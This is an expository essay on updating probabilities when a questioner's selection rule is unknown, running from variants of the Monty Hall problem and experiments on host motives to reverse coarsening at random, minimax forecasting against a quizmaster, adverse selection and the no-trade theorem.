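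Williams's course notes *The Monty Hall Controversy* (1991) trace the host with a = 1 and b = 1/2 to the newspaper columnist Cecil Adams. Adams argued that a host who always offered a switch would soon lose a fortune, because contestants would catch on and switch. He also argued that she wouldn't make the offer only to contestants who had chosen correctly, because contestants would catch on to that too and nobody would accept. Williams replies that she would lose nothing by doing so and might still fool a contestant who hadn't caught on. He adds that a host might prefer to help contestants who had chosen wrongly, if big winners attract viewers and advertisers.

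Adams's worry about contestants catching on seems overstated. As Gill points out, nobody played the final round of the real show repeatedly, and apparently nobody kept a tally of how earlier contestants had done. But Adams's host is a useful borderline case. A contributor to the online discussion *Deviant argumentation regarding Monty Hall problem* asked how often a host should offer a switch after a wrong pick if she always offers one after a right pick and contestants have watched her for years. The answer is half the time, because if she offers it more often, contestants who know this can win more than a third of the time by switching.

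Bob may not know whether the rules bind the host. Suppose he thinks they do with probability r, and that otherwise she will make the offer only if he is right. Then a is 1 and b is r, so he should switch if r is more than 1/2. Even a small doubt about whether the rules bind her lowers his chance of winning by switching. If he is 80 percent sure that they do, that chance is 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62.

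The same gap appears in an older puzzle. Three prisoners, Tom, Dick and Harry, know that one of them will be pardoned and the other two will die. Dick persuades the warden, who knows the outcome, to name one of the other two who will die, and the warden names Harry. The standard solution is that Dick's chance of a pardon is still 1/3 and Tom's has risen to 2/3. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, point out that the warden could have refused to answer, and they found no published version that fully specified his rule. If he answers with probability a when Dick has the pardon and b when he doesn't, Dick's chance after hearing a name is a/(a + 2b). A warden unwilling to discuss executions with a man about to die would answer only if Dick had the pardon, so Dick could be certain of his pardon after hearing either name.

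### A host who doesn't know where the car is

Suppose instead that the host has forgotten where the car is. She randomly opens one of the two doors Bob didn't pick and happens to reveal a goat. In 300 rounds, Bob is right 100 times, and she reveals a goat every time. He is wrong 200 times, and she reveals a goat in about 100 of those rounds and the car in the other 100. So when she reveals a goat, he is right half the time, and switching makes no difference.

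This is consistent with the result that an ignorant questioner's choice gives Bob no evidence, because his evidence comes from what he sees behind door 3, not from the host's choice to open it. He was certain to see a goat if his pick was right and had only an even chance of seeing one if it was wrong. If the host knows where the car is and must follow the rules, Bob is certain to see a goat either way, so seeing one gives him no evidence. But her choice to open door 3 and leave door 2 shut is evidence that the car is behind door 2.

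The critics' answer of 1/2 is therefore correct for a host who reveals a goat by luck. Mueser and Granberg describe a more everyday version, in which a traveller reaches a fork where one of three roads leads to Bath. He chooses road 1. A philosopher has written each road's destination on a separate piece of paper, and the traveller draws one at random and learns that road 3 doesn't go to Bath. Roads 1 and 2 are now equally likely to lead there. People often rule out an option using information that doesn't depend on their first choice, which may be why 1/2 seems so obvious.

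### If the host wants to keep the car

Suppose the host gains whenever Bob loses, and may make the offer or not as she likes. This is a zero-sum game. Let s be the probability that Bob accepts an offer. If he always refused, he would win with probability 1/3. Accepting costs him the car in the a/3 of rounds in which he was right and got an offer, and wins it for him in the 2b/3 of rounds in which he was wrong and got an offer. So his overall chance is

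P(Bob wins) = 1/3 + s(2b − a)/3

If Bob sometimes accepts a switch (s > 0), the host can hurt his chances most by setting a to 1 and b to 0, so that she offers one only when his first pick is right. He then wins with probability (1 − s)/3, which is less than the 1/3 he would get by always refusing, so he never accepts in equilibrium. He should pick a door at random and stay with it, which guarantees him a 1/3 chance of winning the car whatever the host does.

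The host has many strategies that keep Bob's chance of winning to a third. She can never offer a switch, offer one only when he is right, or copy Adams's host. Her offers only have to be such that switching is never better than staying. On average, a must be at least twice b, but Mueser and Granberg show that the condition has to hold for each door she might open. For example, if Adams's host always opened door 2 when Bob had rightly picked door 1, she would open door 3 only if the car was behind door 2. Bob would then be sure to win by switching whenever she opened door 3.

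If the host offers a switch only when the contestant's first choice is right, she does no worse than with the other strategies against a contestant who always refuses, and better than with any of them against one who might accept. This supports Williams's reply to Adams.

If the host wants Bob to win, the equilibrium that seems most natural to Mueser and Granberg is the reverse. She opens a door and offers a switch only when his first pick is wrong, and he always accepts. If she doesn't offer a switch, he knows his first pick was right, so he always gets the car.

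### An afternoon with Monty Hall

In July 1991 Tierney, a reporter for the *New York Times*, visited Monty Hall at his Beverly Hills home to play the game. Hall, who had hosted about 4,500 programmes, set up three small cardboard doors on his dining table. He used an ignition key for the car, and a packet of raisins and a roll of sweets for the goats.

They began with the rules that vos Savant had in mind. Tierney stayed with his first door for 10 rounds and won 4 cars, then switched for 10 rounds and won 8. These results are close to the expected 3.3 and 6.7. With so few rounds, though, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in 12 even if switching made no difference. Hall agreed that vos Savant was right. Then he reread her column carefully and suggested more rounds.

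In the first of these, Tierney picked door 1, and Hall opened it and told him he had won a goat. Tierney protested that he hadn't had a chance to switch. Hall asked where it said he had to offer one every time.

In the second, Tierney again picked door 1, and Hall opened door 3 to show him a goat. As Tierney was about to switch to door 2, Hall offered him $3,000 not to. Tierney refused, and Hall raised the offer in steps to $5,000. Tierney still switched, and got a goat. Hall explained that he had known the car was behind door 1, and that the higher he bid, the more Tierney thought it was behind door 2.

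Hall won the next eight rounds too, making ten in a row. If Tierney's first pick was wrong, Hall opened that door at once, and if it was right, he let Tierney switch. This is the host with a = 1 and b = 0. Tierney could have won a car only by ignoring vos Savant's advice to switch.

The bribe was a trick of the kind Carol might play with her coin. A contestant who is offered $5,000 not to switch will naturally infer that switching would win the car. Hall relied on Tierney to infer this and switch, so that Hall wouldn't have to pay. Read literally, the offer let Tierney keep door 1 and take the cash, so accepting it would have won him both the car and the $5,000. Hall's own advice was to take the $5,000 and go home.

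Hall said that contestants who had seen an empty door thought the chance that the prize was behind their own door had risen to 1 in 2, and hated to give that door up however much money he offered. He knew the chance was still 1 in 3. Tierney says that Hall didn't have to offer contestants a switch on the show, and usually didn't.

Tierney also consulted two people who had analysed versions of the puzzle before vos Savant. Martin Gardner, who had published the three prisoners problem in *Scientific American* in 1959, said that the puzzle is well formed only if it is clear that the host must always open an empty door and offer the switch. Otherwise, a malevolent host could ensure that switching never wins. The probabilist Persi Diaconis said that, strictly, the question "cannot be answered without knowing the motivation of the host."

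Diaconis's verdict needs a small correction, because the host's motivation matters only if the rules don't bind her, and then only as a clue to a and b. Gardner's remedy is to have her promise in advance to open a door and offer a switch. A contestant who gets this promise and believes it can ignore her motivation.

Vos Savant accepted that her wording was ambiguous but called it a minor matter, and said that the professors who criticized her had never raised it. She wouldn't have minded that objection, because it would have shown that they understood the problem. Her reply seems fair, since Sachs's argument, for instance, would have given 1/2 even if she had spelled out every rule. She later wrote that nothing she had published gave readers a significant reason to see the host as anything more than "an agent of chance". That is a natural assumption in a puzzle, but it would be a poor one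 about a real host, who has a budget and might choose when to offer a switch.

### Why switching dominates only if the offer is compulsory

When the host has to offer a switch, one argument for switching uses no probabilities. Gnedin (2011), in *The Monty Hall Problem*, compares picking door 1 and staying with picking door 2 and switching. The first plan wins only if the car is behind door 1. The second plan also wins in that case, because the host has to open door 3 and offer door 1, and it wins if the car is behind door 3 as well. The second plan therefore does at least as well wherever the car is, and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance.

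| Car behind | Pick door 1 and stay | Pick door 2 and switch, if the host must make the offer | Pick door 2 and accept any offer, if she makes it only after a right pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | wins | wins | loses |
| Door 2 | loses | loses | loses |
| Door 3 | loses | wins | loses |

A contestant who has already picked door 1 can't go back and pick door 2, and if the doors aren't equally likely, he may be right to stay. Suppose the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Bob has picked door 1 because it is the most likely. Staying wins with probability 0.6 and always switching with probability 0.4. But *The Monty Hall Problem in the Game Theory Class* (Gnedin, 2018) shows that he should have picked the least likely door and then switched, which would have won with probability 0.9. Gill likewise stresses that the contestant makes two decisions and that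 most discussions start at the second.

Gnedin also shows why no strategy can guarantee Bob more than a 2/3 chance of winning. Under any plan, there is at least one door where he can't win the car. This is his first pick if he always switches, or a door he would refuse to switch to if there is one. So if the car is equally likely to be behind each door, he loses at least a third of the time. If he picks at random and always switches, he loses exactly a third of the time, wherever the host puts the car and whichever losing door she prefers to open. Gill calls this strategy "symmetrize and switch", and it gives him the best guarantee when the host must offer a switch.

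The dominance argument fails once the host can withhold the offer. If the car is behind door 1, the plan to pick door 2 and switch wins only if she offers Bob the switch. If she instead opens door 2 and sends him home with the goat, he loses a car he would have won by picking door 1 and staying. Under Hall's rule in the final ten rounds, shown in the last column of the table, the plan to stay always does at least as well as the plan to switch. If the host offers a switch only after a wrong pick, the plan to switch always wins. So neither plan dominates the other when her rule is left open.

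Gnedin advises contestants who have any doubts about the host's intentions to always switch, because switching is safe. This advice is sound under Gnedin's rules, which require the host to offer a switch. In Tierney's last ten rounds, Hall didn't have to offer one, and switching lost Tierney the car every time his first pick was right. In a zero-sum game, requiring the offer doubles the chance of winning that the contestant can guarantee, from one-third to two-thirds.

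### Do people respond to the host's motives?

Most people say they would stay with their first door when they first see the puzzle. Staying would make sense if they suspected the host of trickery, so Mueser and Granberg tested whether people's choices depend on the host's motives. They gave 328 students hypothetical versions of the problem. Some read that the host must open a losing door and offer a switch. Others read only that she had done so this time. A third group read that she opens one of the three doors at random.

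When the host had no stated motive, 19, 11 and 18 percent of the students in the three groups switched on their first problem, which is no more variation than chance would produce. The students then considered a host who wanted them to lose and one who wanted them to win. In some later problems, the host also offered them $100 to switch.

| What the students read about the host | Wants them to lose | Wants them to win | Wants them to lose, offers $100 | Wants them to win, offers $100 |
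|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must open a losing door and offer a switch | 32% | 28% | 56% | 78% |
| Rule not stated | 11% | 30% | 33% | 67% |
| Opens any door at random | 27% | 29% | 46% | 79% |

*Percentage of students who switched*

Without the money, her motives affected the students' answers only where her rule was open, as they should. With the money, her motives affected answers in all three groups. This is also sensible, because the rules didn't require her to pay anyone, so her decision to pay might depend on where the car was. Up to a third of the students who explained their answers about the hostile host with $100 said they had stayed because her offer suggested that switching would lose.

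As a group, the students could distinguish what the host had to do from what she chose to do, even though about 80 percent of them had put the chances at 1/2 each when she had no stated motive. But the main result without money rests on 53 students, of whom about 6 switched when the host was hostile and about 16 when she was friendly. These students had nothing at stake, and each had considered both hosts, which may have drawn their attention to the difference.

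Mueser and Granberg suggest that people stay because staying suits situations they meet more often, such as dealing with a knowledgeable opponent or getting information from a neutral source. The evidence supports this for about a fifth of the students, who seemed to switch only when it was safe. The explanation is less convincing for the 70 percent who stayed even when the host wanted them to win, since they can't have been protecting themselves from her. Many of them wrote that their first choice is usually right. In *Cross-cultural comparison of responses to the Monty Hall Dilemma* (1999), Granberg found a similar habit among students in Brazil, China, Sweden and the United States, who tended to stay whether or not they should have switched.

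Gill describes an experiment in which pigeons did better, learning to switch by playing the compulsory version repeatedly, without needing any view about the host. A pigeon that played enough rounds by Hall's later rule would presumably learn to stay. But this learning depends on the host keeping to one rule. A host who could predict which contestants switch would offer them the switch only when their first choice was right, and could offer it freely to those who always stay.

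## Updating when the questioner's rule is unknown

In the three-door game, Bob could work out whether to switch because he knew how often the host would offer a switch when his first pick was right and when it was wrong. With a stranger, he may know what she could have said but not how she chose. He can assume that how she chose doesn't matter, which is sometimes correct, or he can look for an answer that does reasonably well whatever her rule is.

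### A die and two reports

*Robust Probability Updating* begins with a speaker who makes a statement instead of asking a question. Alice throws a fair die where Bob can't see it. She can tell him "it's 1 to 4" or "it's 3 to 6", and she always tells the truth. She says "1 to 4". How likely is it that she threw a 3?

Alice had to say "1 to 4" if she threw a 1 or a 2, but could choose between the two reports if she threw a 3 or a 4. Suppose she tosses a coin when both reports are true. In 6,000 throws, she will say "1 to 4" after all of the roughly 2,000 throws of 1 or 2 and about half of the 2,000 throws of 3 or 4, which makes about 3,000 times. About 500 of those reports follow a 3, so the probability of a 3 is 1/6, not the 1/4 Bob first gets by treating the four remaining numbers as equally likely.

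| What Alice says after a 3 or a 4 | P(3) after "1 to 4" | P(3) after "3 to 6" |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Always "1 to 4" | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always "3 to 6" | 0 | 1/4 |
| "1 to 4" after a 3, "3 to 6" after a 4 | 1/3 | 0 |

Bob's 1/4 comes from naive updating, which uses the content of Alice's report and ignores why she chose it. No rule for choosing reports makes 1/4 correct for both of them. If Alice says "1 to 4" whenever she truthfully can, 1/4 is correct for that report, but "3 to 6" then means that she threw a 5 or a 6, and Bob would be wrong to give 3 any chance after hearing it.

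### When the naive answer is right

In 1991 the statisticians Heitjan and Rubin showed that naive updating is correct when a report is equally likely under every outcome compatible with it. They called this condition coarsening at random, where "coarsening" means replacing an exact outcome with a set of possible ones. By the odds rule, a report that meets this condition doesn't change the relative odds of the outcomes it allows, so Bob only has to cross out the others. Coarsening at random is the counterpart, for reports, of ignorable selection.

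The condition always holds if the possible reports don't overlap. If Alice could say only "1 to 3" or "4 to 6", she would have just one true report to give for each number. A questionnaire that asks for someone's decade of birth works this way, because everyone born in the 1950s has to tick the same box. *Updating Probabilities* proves that only reports without overlap guarantee the condition, whatever the speaker's rule and the prior probabilities.

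If a speaker has two overlapping reports and uses both, the condition fails unless the overlap is certain or impossible. In the die example, Alice has to say "1 to 4" after a 1 and "3 to 6" after a 5. After a 3, the condition would therefore require her always to say "1 to 4" and also always to say "3 to 6", but she can give only one report.

With more possible reports, naive updating can be correct even when the reports overlap. Suppose Alice tosses a coin before she looks at the die, to decide whether to answer "Is it even?" or "Is it above 3?", and then tells Bob the answer. "Even" and "above 3" overlap, since both are true of 4 and 6. Bob can still update naively, because Alice says "even" with probability 1/2 whether the die shows 2, 4 or 6. The condition holds because she picked the question before she knew anything about the die.

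The odds can also be even when the host knows where the car is. A game-show host might choose at random between the two losing doors, even if Bob picked one of them. If Bob picks door 1 and she opens door 3, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, so vos Savant's critics would have been right about this host too.

Statisticians often rely on the condition when data are missing. If a clinic's scales break down on random days, the missing weights will resemble the recorded ones, but if patients who have gained weight skip their appointments, the missing weights will differ. The clinic may not be able to tell from the records alone which has happened. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, however often each report turns up, some process that meets the condition could have produced those frequencies. They summed this up as "CAR is everything". *Updating Probabilities*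 replies that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because such a process may assign zero probability to outcomes that we know are possible. If Alice makes each of her two reports half the time, the condition could hold only if her die never landed on 3 or 4, or never landed on anything else. Bob knows that the die is fair, so he can rule out both.

### A game against the speaker

If Bob doesn't know Alice's rule, he can still compare forecasts by how badly each could turn out. *Robust Probability Updating* treats this as a zero-sum game between a quizmaster and a contestant, which has four steps:

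1. Chance picks an outcome, with prior probabilities that both players know.
2. The quizmaster sees the outcome and sends a message, which has to be true.
3. The contestant sees only the message and gives a probability to each outcome.
4. He pays a penalty that depends on his forecast and the true outcome, and the quizmaster gains what he pays.

The quizmaster's strategy is a selection rule, and the contestant's strategy is a forecast for each message he might receive. The contestant's worst-case strategy minimizes his largest expected penalty across all the rules the quizmaster could use.

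The answer may depend on the penalty, or loss function. A standard choice is the logarithmic penalty, −log₂ q, where q is the probability the contestant gave to the true outcome. The penalty is 1 if q is 1/2, 2 if q is 1/4, and increases by 1 each time q halves.

With this penalty, Bob's worst-case strategy after "1 to 4" is to assign a probability of 1/3 to each of 1 and 2, and 1/6 to each of 3 and 4. After "3 to 6", he assigns 1/3 to each of 5 and 6, and again 1/6 to each of 3 and 4.

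With this strategy, Bob's average penalty is about 1.92 whatever rule Alice uses, because she has a choice only after a 3 or a 4, and he then assigns the true number a probability of 1/6 whichever message she sends. No other strategy can guarantee him a lower average. If Alice tosses a coin when both reports are true, Bob's forecasts are exactly correct, and under this penalty no forecast does better on average than the correct one. Any other strategy would therefore average at least 1.92 against that rule.

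The naive forecast of 1/4 for each number has a loss of exactly 2, whatever Alice does. Bob's hedged forecast is therefore slightly better against every possible speaker, including a friendly one.

The guarantee covers only average penalties, so Bob's individual probabilities may not match the true frequencies. When he hears "1 to 4", he gives 1 a probability of 1/3, but the true frequency of 1s after that report can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, depending on her rule.

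### Reversing the condition

In equilibrium, Bob must give 3 the same probability after "1 to 4" as after "3 to 6", and the same is true of 4. Suppose he gave 3 a lower probability after "1 to 4". If Alice wanted him to do badly, she would say "1 to 4" every time she threw a 3. But 3 would then be more common after "1 to 4", so Bob should raise his probability for it after that message.

*Robust Probability Updating* calls this condition reverse coarsening at random, or RCAR. Ordinary coarsening at random requires a message to be equally likely under every outcome compatible with it, while RCAR requires an outcome to be equally likely after every message compatible with it. If the quizmaster never sends some message, these probabilities must also add up to no more than 1 across the outcomes that message allows. For the logarithmic penalty, a quizmaster's rule is worst for the contestant exactly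 when it satisfies RCAR.

RCAR solves the die problem quickly. The number 3 is compatible with everything Alice could say, so under RCAR its probability must be the same whatever she says. Bob's probabilities for 3, averaged over her messages, must equal his prior of 1/6, so each is 1/6. The same goes for 4. If Alice says "1 to 4", the remaining 2/3 is split equally between 1 and 2, so each has probability 1/3.

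The same reasoning applies whenever an outcome is compatible with every message. In the compulsory version of the three doors, the host can never open the door Bob picked, so both of her possible messages are compatible with the car being behind it. The probability that the car is there therefore stays at 1/3, and the other shut door gets 2/3.

Finding the answer is not always this easy. *Computing Minimax Decisions with Incomplete Observations* (Van Ommen, 2017) gives an efficient method for some sets of messages, but other sets may require searching through many combinations. In one example with six outcomes and three messages, the answer involves the square root of 5, even though all the priors are 1/5 or 1/10.

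### When the penalty matters

Bob might face a different penalty, such as the squared distance between his forecast and the truth, summed over all the outcomes. For the fair die, this penalty gives the same answer as the logarithmic one because the two messages are symmetric, but in other games the answers can differ.

Suppose the car is behind one of four doors, with probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for doors 1 to 4. The quizmaster must truthfully say either "door 1 or 2" or "door 2, 3 or 4". Door 2 is compatible with both messages, so under the logarithmic penalty its probability is 1/3 after either message. Under the squared penalty, it is 0.38 after "door 1 or 2" and 0.28 after "door 2, 3 or 4".

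The logarithmic penalty depends only on the probability Bob gave to the true door, while the squared penalty also depends on how he spread the rest. If the car was behind door 2 and Bob gave that door a probability of 1/3 after either message, his squared penalty would be 8/9 after "door 1 or 2", when the other 2/3 was all on door 1, but only 6/9 after the other message, when it was split equally between doors 3 and 4. The quizmaster would therefore prefer to say "door 1 or 2". Bob can remove this advantage by giving door 2 a higher probability after that message and a lower one after the other, until the penalty would be the same either way.

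*Robust Probability Updating* identifies the two kinds of message sets for which this problem can't arise, at least for penalties that treat all outcomes alike and meet some technical conditions. Either each message leaves at most two outcomes possible, or the messages form a matroid. In a matroid, if you remove from one message an outcome that a second message rules out, you can replace it with an outcome found only in the second and get another possible message. For example, messages form a matroid if each rules out exactly one outcome, or if the quizmaster may leave any two of five doors shut. For any other set of messages that doesn't split into separate games and has no message contained in another, the logarithmic and squared penalties give different answers under some priors.

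The three-door game belongs to both kinds, which helps explain why people can discuss it without mentioning penalties. The die belongs to neither. Replacing the 1 in "1 to 4" with a 5 gives "2 to 5", which Alice can't say, so a loaded die could have two different worst-case answers.

Betting gives one reason to prefer the logarithmic penalty. A gambler might bet on the die repeatedly, each time spreading all his capital over the numbers and reinvesting his winnings. After "1 to 4", he gets the best guaranteed growth by putting a third on 1, a third on 2 and a sixth each on 3 and 4, whatever the payoffs on the numbers.

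If Bob has to name a single number, he can say 1 after "1 to 4" and 5 after "3 to 6". He will then be right whenever Alice throws a 1 or a 5, which is a third of the time, whatever her rule is. If he instead says 3 after "1 to 4" and 4 after "3 to 6", an Alice who knows this can make sure he is never right by saying "3 to 6" after every 3 and "1 to 4" after every 4. The naive forecast doesn't reflect this difference, because after "1 to 4" it gives 1 and 3 the same probability.

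Bob sometimes needs to choose at random too. Suppose a car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors, and the quizmaster may open either of the two losing doors. Bob then guesses which of the two closed doors hides the car. If the quizmaster can predict his guesses, she can make him wrong at least two-thirds of the time, but if he tosses a coin to choose between the doors, he is wrong half the time, whatever she does.

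### A message that rules nothing out

Alice's report about the die ruled out two numbers, but an ordinary question usually rules out no answers, because she could have asked it whatever the answer was. If Bob knows nothing about her rule, every answer is compatible with everything she might ask, so every answer keeps its prior probability, by the same reasoning that kept the probability of 3 at 1/6.

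Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, work through a case like this. Suppose Bob's prior for E is 2/3. Alice may or may not ask him about E, and either way he must guess whether it is true. He allows for every rule she could be using to decide whether to ask. If he always guesses that E is true, he will be wrong a third of the time. No other plan guarantees a lower error rate, because her choice might have nothing to do with E.

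But suppose Bob waits until she has asked before considering the worst case. She might ask only when E is true, or only when it is false, so the probability of E given her question could be anything from 0 to 1. His safest option is then to toss a coin, which makes him wrong half the time. If she doesn't ask, the same reasoning leads him to toss a coin too. So before he hears anything, his best plan is to say yes, but he already knows he will abandon it whether or not she asks. This is called time inconsistency, and it can't arise if Bob has a single probability for each of her possible rules.

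The widening of his range from exactly 2/3 to anything at all is called dilation. In a simple example from the statistician Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the second has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. Once you have seen the first, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Two games against a bookie

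Grünwald and Halpern explain the inconsistency with two games in which an adversarial bookie chooses from the probability distributions that Bob considers possible. Each distribution corresponds to a rule that Alice might follow.

In the first game, the bookie chooses Alice's rule before anyone knows whether she will ask. Bob then sees whether she asks and makes his guess, and the bookie gains whatever Bob loses. In the second game, Bob and the bookie both see whether Alice asks, and then the bookie chooses the rule that determines how likely E is.

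The bookie can do Bob more harm in the second game. In the first, he could have Alice ask exactly when E is false, so that her question proves E false and her silence proves it true. Bob would still be right 2/3 of the time if he always said yes. The prior of 2/3 limits the bookie because the more a question counts against E, the more silence has to count in its favour. In the second game, the bookie chooses the rule after seeing whether Alice asks, so he can pick one that makes whatever she did evidence against E. Saying yes no longer guarantees Bob a 2/3 chance of being right, and his best strategy is to toss a coin.

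Grünwald and Halpern conclude that Bob isn't really inconsistent. In the first game, he should keep to his original plan even after Alice has asked, and in the second he should toss a coin, as he should have planned to do. Learning what Alice did can leave Bob worse off in the second game, because the bookie learns it too and may be able to use it better.

The two approaches agree if Bob can combine any probabilities he allows for the messages with any probabilities he allows for the answer after each one. In that case, he can safely wait for a message and then update every distribution in the set. His prior of 2/3 breaks this condition because it excludes any rule that makes E certainly false after both the question and silence.

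The first game is the better model in most real cases, because Alice's reasons for asking exist before she asks and E is usually already true or false. The second game fits better if she can still affect the answer. Suppose she asks, "Do you think I'll be on time tomorrow?" and decides when to leave home after hearing Bob's answer. Her record of arriving on time on two days out of three doesn't limit what she can do tomorrow.

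Van Ommen describes an alternative in which Bob keeps the whole set of distributions instead of settling on one. After hearing that the die shows "1 to 4", he would say only that the probability of a 3 is between 0 and 1/3. This range is certain to include the right answer. But if he then guards against the worst distribution in the set under the logarithmic penalty, he gives each of the four numbers 1/4, because the lowest average penalty he can achieve is highest when they are equally likely. This is the naive forecast, which gives an average penalty of 2 instead of 1.92. To guarantee the lower penalty, he also has to consider what he would have forecast after "3 to 6".

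Bob may face a similar choice if he wants his probabilities to match frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 10 percent of the days for which she gives a 10 percent chance of rain. Grünwald and Halpern extend this idea to sets of probabilities. They prove that an update rule that is always calibrated, and no vaguer than necessary, must update the whole set, either on the exact message or on a group of messages that includes it. Bob may therefore have to choose between a range that is sure to be calibrated and a single forecast with the lowest worst-case penalty.

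They also prove that ignoring the message is a best plan if, for every prior Bob allows, one of the speaker's possible rules makes the message independent of the answer. This condition holds for the game-show host who can withhold her offer, because she might never make one, but not for the die, because "1 to 4" always excludes 5 and 6.

Ignoring the question is safe only if the questioner can't choose which claim Bob has to judge. The informed adversary in the ten-box game could choose, so Bob lost heavily if he relied on the prior and always said no. The prior is the chance that a randomly chosen box is full, and she could point to a full one more often than that.

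### Probability against a particular opponent

The idea that a probability can depend on one's opponent in a bet predates this work. In *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, Halpern and Tuttle (1993) studied systems in which chance settles some events and other events have no probabilities. They showed that different ways of assigning probabilities in such a system correspond to betting against different opponents.

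Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. Bob can safely accept an even bet on heads from Alice if she hasn't looked. Accepting the same bet from Carol isn't safe if she has looked and can choose whether to offer it, even though Bob knows just as much about the coin.

Halpern and Tuttle distinguish three adversaries. The first makes the choices that have no probability, such as which of two differently weighted coins to toss. The second represents what Bob's opponent knows, which is where Carol and Alice differ. The third chooses when the bet takes place, which matters in systems whose parts don't share a clock. Someone who watches repeated tosses of a fair coin and chooses when to ask Bob about the latest one can make that toss as likely or unlikely to be heads as she wants.

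### Few questioners are pure enemies

People rarely choose their words to be as unhelpful as possible. A newspaper wants to sell copies, a company wants its results to look good, and sometimes the "speaker" is a faulty sensor with no motive. *Robust Probability Updating* accepts this but replies that its guarantee doesn't depend on motive. If Bob doesn't know how the speaker chooses and doesn't want to make assumptions about it, the worst-case strategy limits his expected penalty, and any strategy without that property could leave him with a larger one.

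The reply is convincing in the die example. Bob's hedged forecast beats the naive one whatever rule Alice follows, and it is exactly right if she tosses a coin, as someone with no hostile intent might well do. Knowing her rule would reduce his average penalty by at most another third of a unit. Worst-case reasoning is also less pessimistic than it sounds. Grünwald and Halpern point out that it often gives the same answer as an ordinary prior that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, and that it agrees with the usual advice to switch in the three-door game.

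Assuming that a questioner is hostile can still worsen forecasts when she isn't. *Robust Probability Updating* leaves open how large this loss can be, but it can be calculated for one of the paper's examples. Four doors stand in a row, and the car is behind them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The quizmaster leaves shut the door with the car and one door next to it. A hostile quizmaster never leaves doors 2 and 3 shut, so Bob, who assumes she is hostile, gives doors 1 and 2 even chances when he sees those two shut, and gives door 4 a probability of 2/3 when he sees doors 3 and 4 shut. If she actually chooses at random when she has a choice, the correct probabilities are 2/3 for door 1 when doors 1 and 2 are shut and 4/5 for door 4 when doors 3 and 4 are shut. Assuming that Bob splits his forecast evenly when he sees doors 2 and 3 shut, his average logarithmic penalty is 0.89, compared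 with 0.84 if he had known her rule.

The loss can be much larger when the message is a bare question. Suppose Alice knows whether E is true and asks about it only when it is. If Bob sticks to his prior of 2/3 and always says yes, he is wrong a third of the time, although he could have been right every time by saying yes when she asks and no when she doesn't. He is guaranteed only the accuracy he would have if he couldn't hear whether she asked.

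He can do better if he knows something about her rule, even without the exact probabilities. Suppose his prior for some other claim is 0.3, and he is sure that Alice is at least five times as likely to ask about it if it is true. Her question then raises his probability to at least 0.68, and he should say yes whichever of the remaining rules she follows. If he is sure only that she is no less likely to ask when it is true, the worst case is still that her question is no evidence either way, and his best guarantee still comes from saying no.

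## Offers to bet or trade

Someone who offers Bob a bet probably expects to make money from it, so he knows at least one thing about her selection rule. She gains if he wrongly says yes to "Will you take this bet?", and she has often chosen the claim, the side and the odds.

Suppose Bob gives E a probability of 0.6, and a stranger offers to bet him a dollar at even odds that E is false. By his own figures, he would make 20 cents on average by accepting. But she may know whether E is true, in which case she would offer this bet only if it's false. If she knows with probability k, and would offer the bet anyway if she didn't know, then

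P(E | offer) = 0.6(1 − k) / [0.6(1 − k) + 0.4]

This falls to 0.5 when k is 1/3, so Bob should refuse if he thinks the chance that she knows the answer is more than 1/3. If his prior were 0.9, he could accept unless k was more than 8/9.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. Offers tend to come from people whose private information makes the offer bad for you.

### Used cars and health insurance

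Adverse selection can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, as Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"*. In his model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner knows his own car's quality, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold.

At a price p, only owners whose cars have quality p or less will sell. The average quality of these cars is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers would therefore lose money on average at any price, so nobody trades.

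The average car is worth 1.5 to a buyer, but at that price the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them, so the average car still on sale is worth only 1.125 to a buyer. If the price drops to 1.125, more owners withdraw, and each further round of withdrawals cuts the price by another quarter. If the owners knew no more than the buyers, all the cars could sell at a price between 1 and 1.5, because an owner's willingness to sell would not be evidence about his car.

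The collapse depends on how much more buyers value the cars than sellers do. If a car were worth 2.5 times as much to a buyer as to its seller, the cars on sale at price p would be worth 1.25p to buyers on average, and people would trade despite the adverse selection.

Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance, and why insurers didn't just raise their premiums. People know more about their own health than an insurer does, so when the premium rises, the healthiest customers are the first to leave. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. This fits his explanation, but most medical insurance came through group policies, often tied to a job, so retirement could account for some of the drop.

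According to an insurance textbook that Akerlof quotes, companies tend to examine people more closely when they seek health insurance without an agent approaching them first. The insurer is in Bob's position here. If its agent starts the conversation, the customer's health has less to do with why they are talking.

### The no-trade theorem

A grain trader gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Should he use it to speculate? Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under four conditions he can't gain by doing so:

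1. Before anyone received private information, the traders had already made every trade that would benefit them all.
2. None of the traders likes risk for its own sake.
3. They agree on how likely each piece of information would be in each state of the world, though they may disagree about how likely the states are.
4. When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone is willing. Everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

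Under these conditions, any trade that everyone accepts makes no one better off. If all the traders dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after the traders receive their information, it is common knowledge that they are all willing to make a trade and that at least one expects to gain from it. Let R be the set of states consistent with this common knowledge. In every state in R, each trader's information makes him willing to trade.

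Before receiving any information, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade if the state turned out to be in R, and otherwise to do nothing. Each would have expected to do at least as well with the contract as without it, because whenever the state was in R, he would be willing to trade given what he had learned. At least one would have expected to do better.

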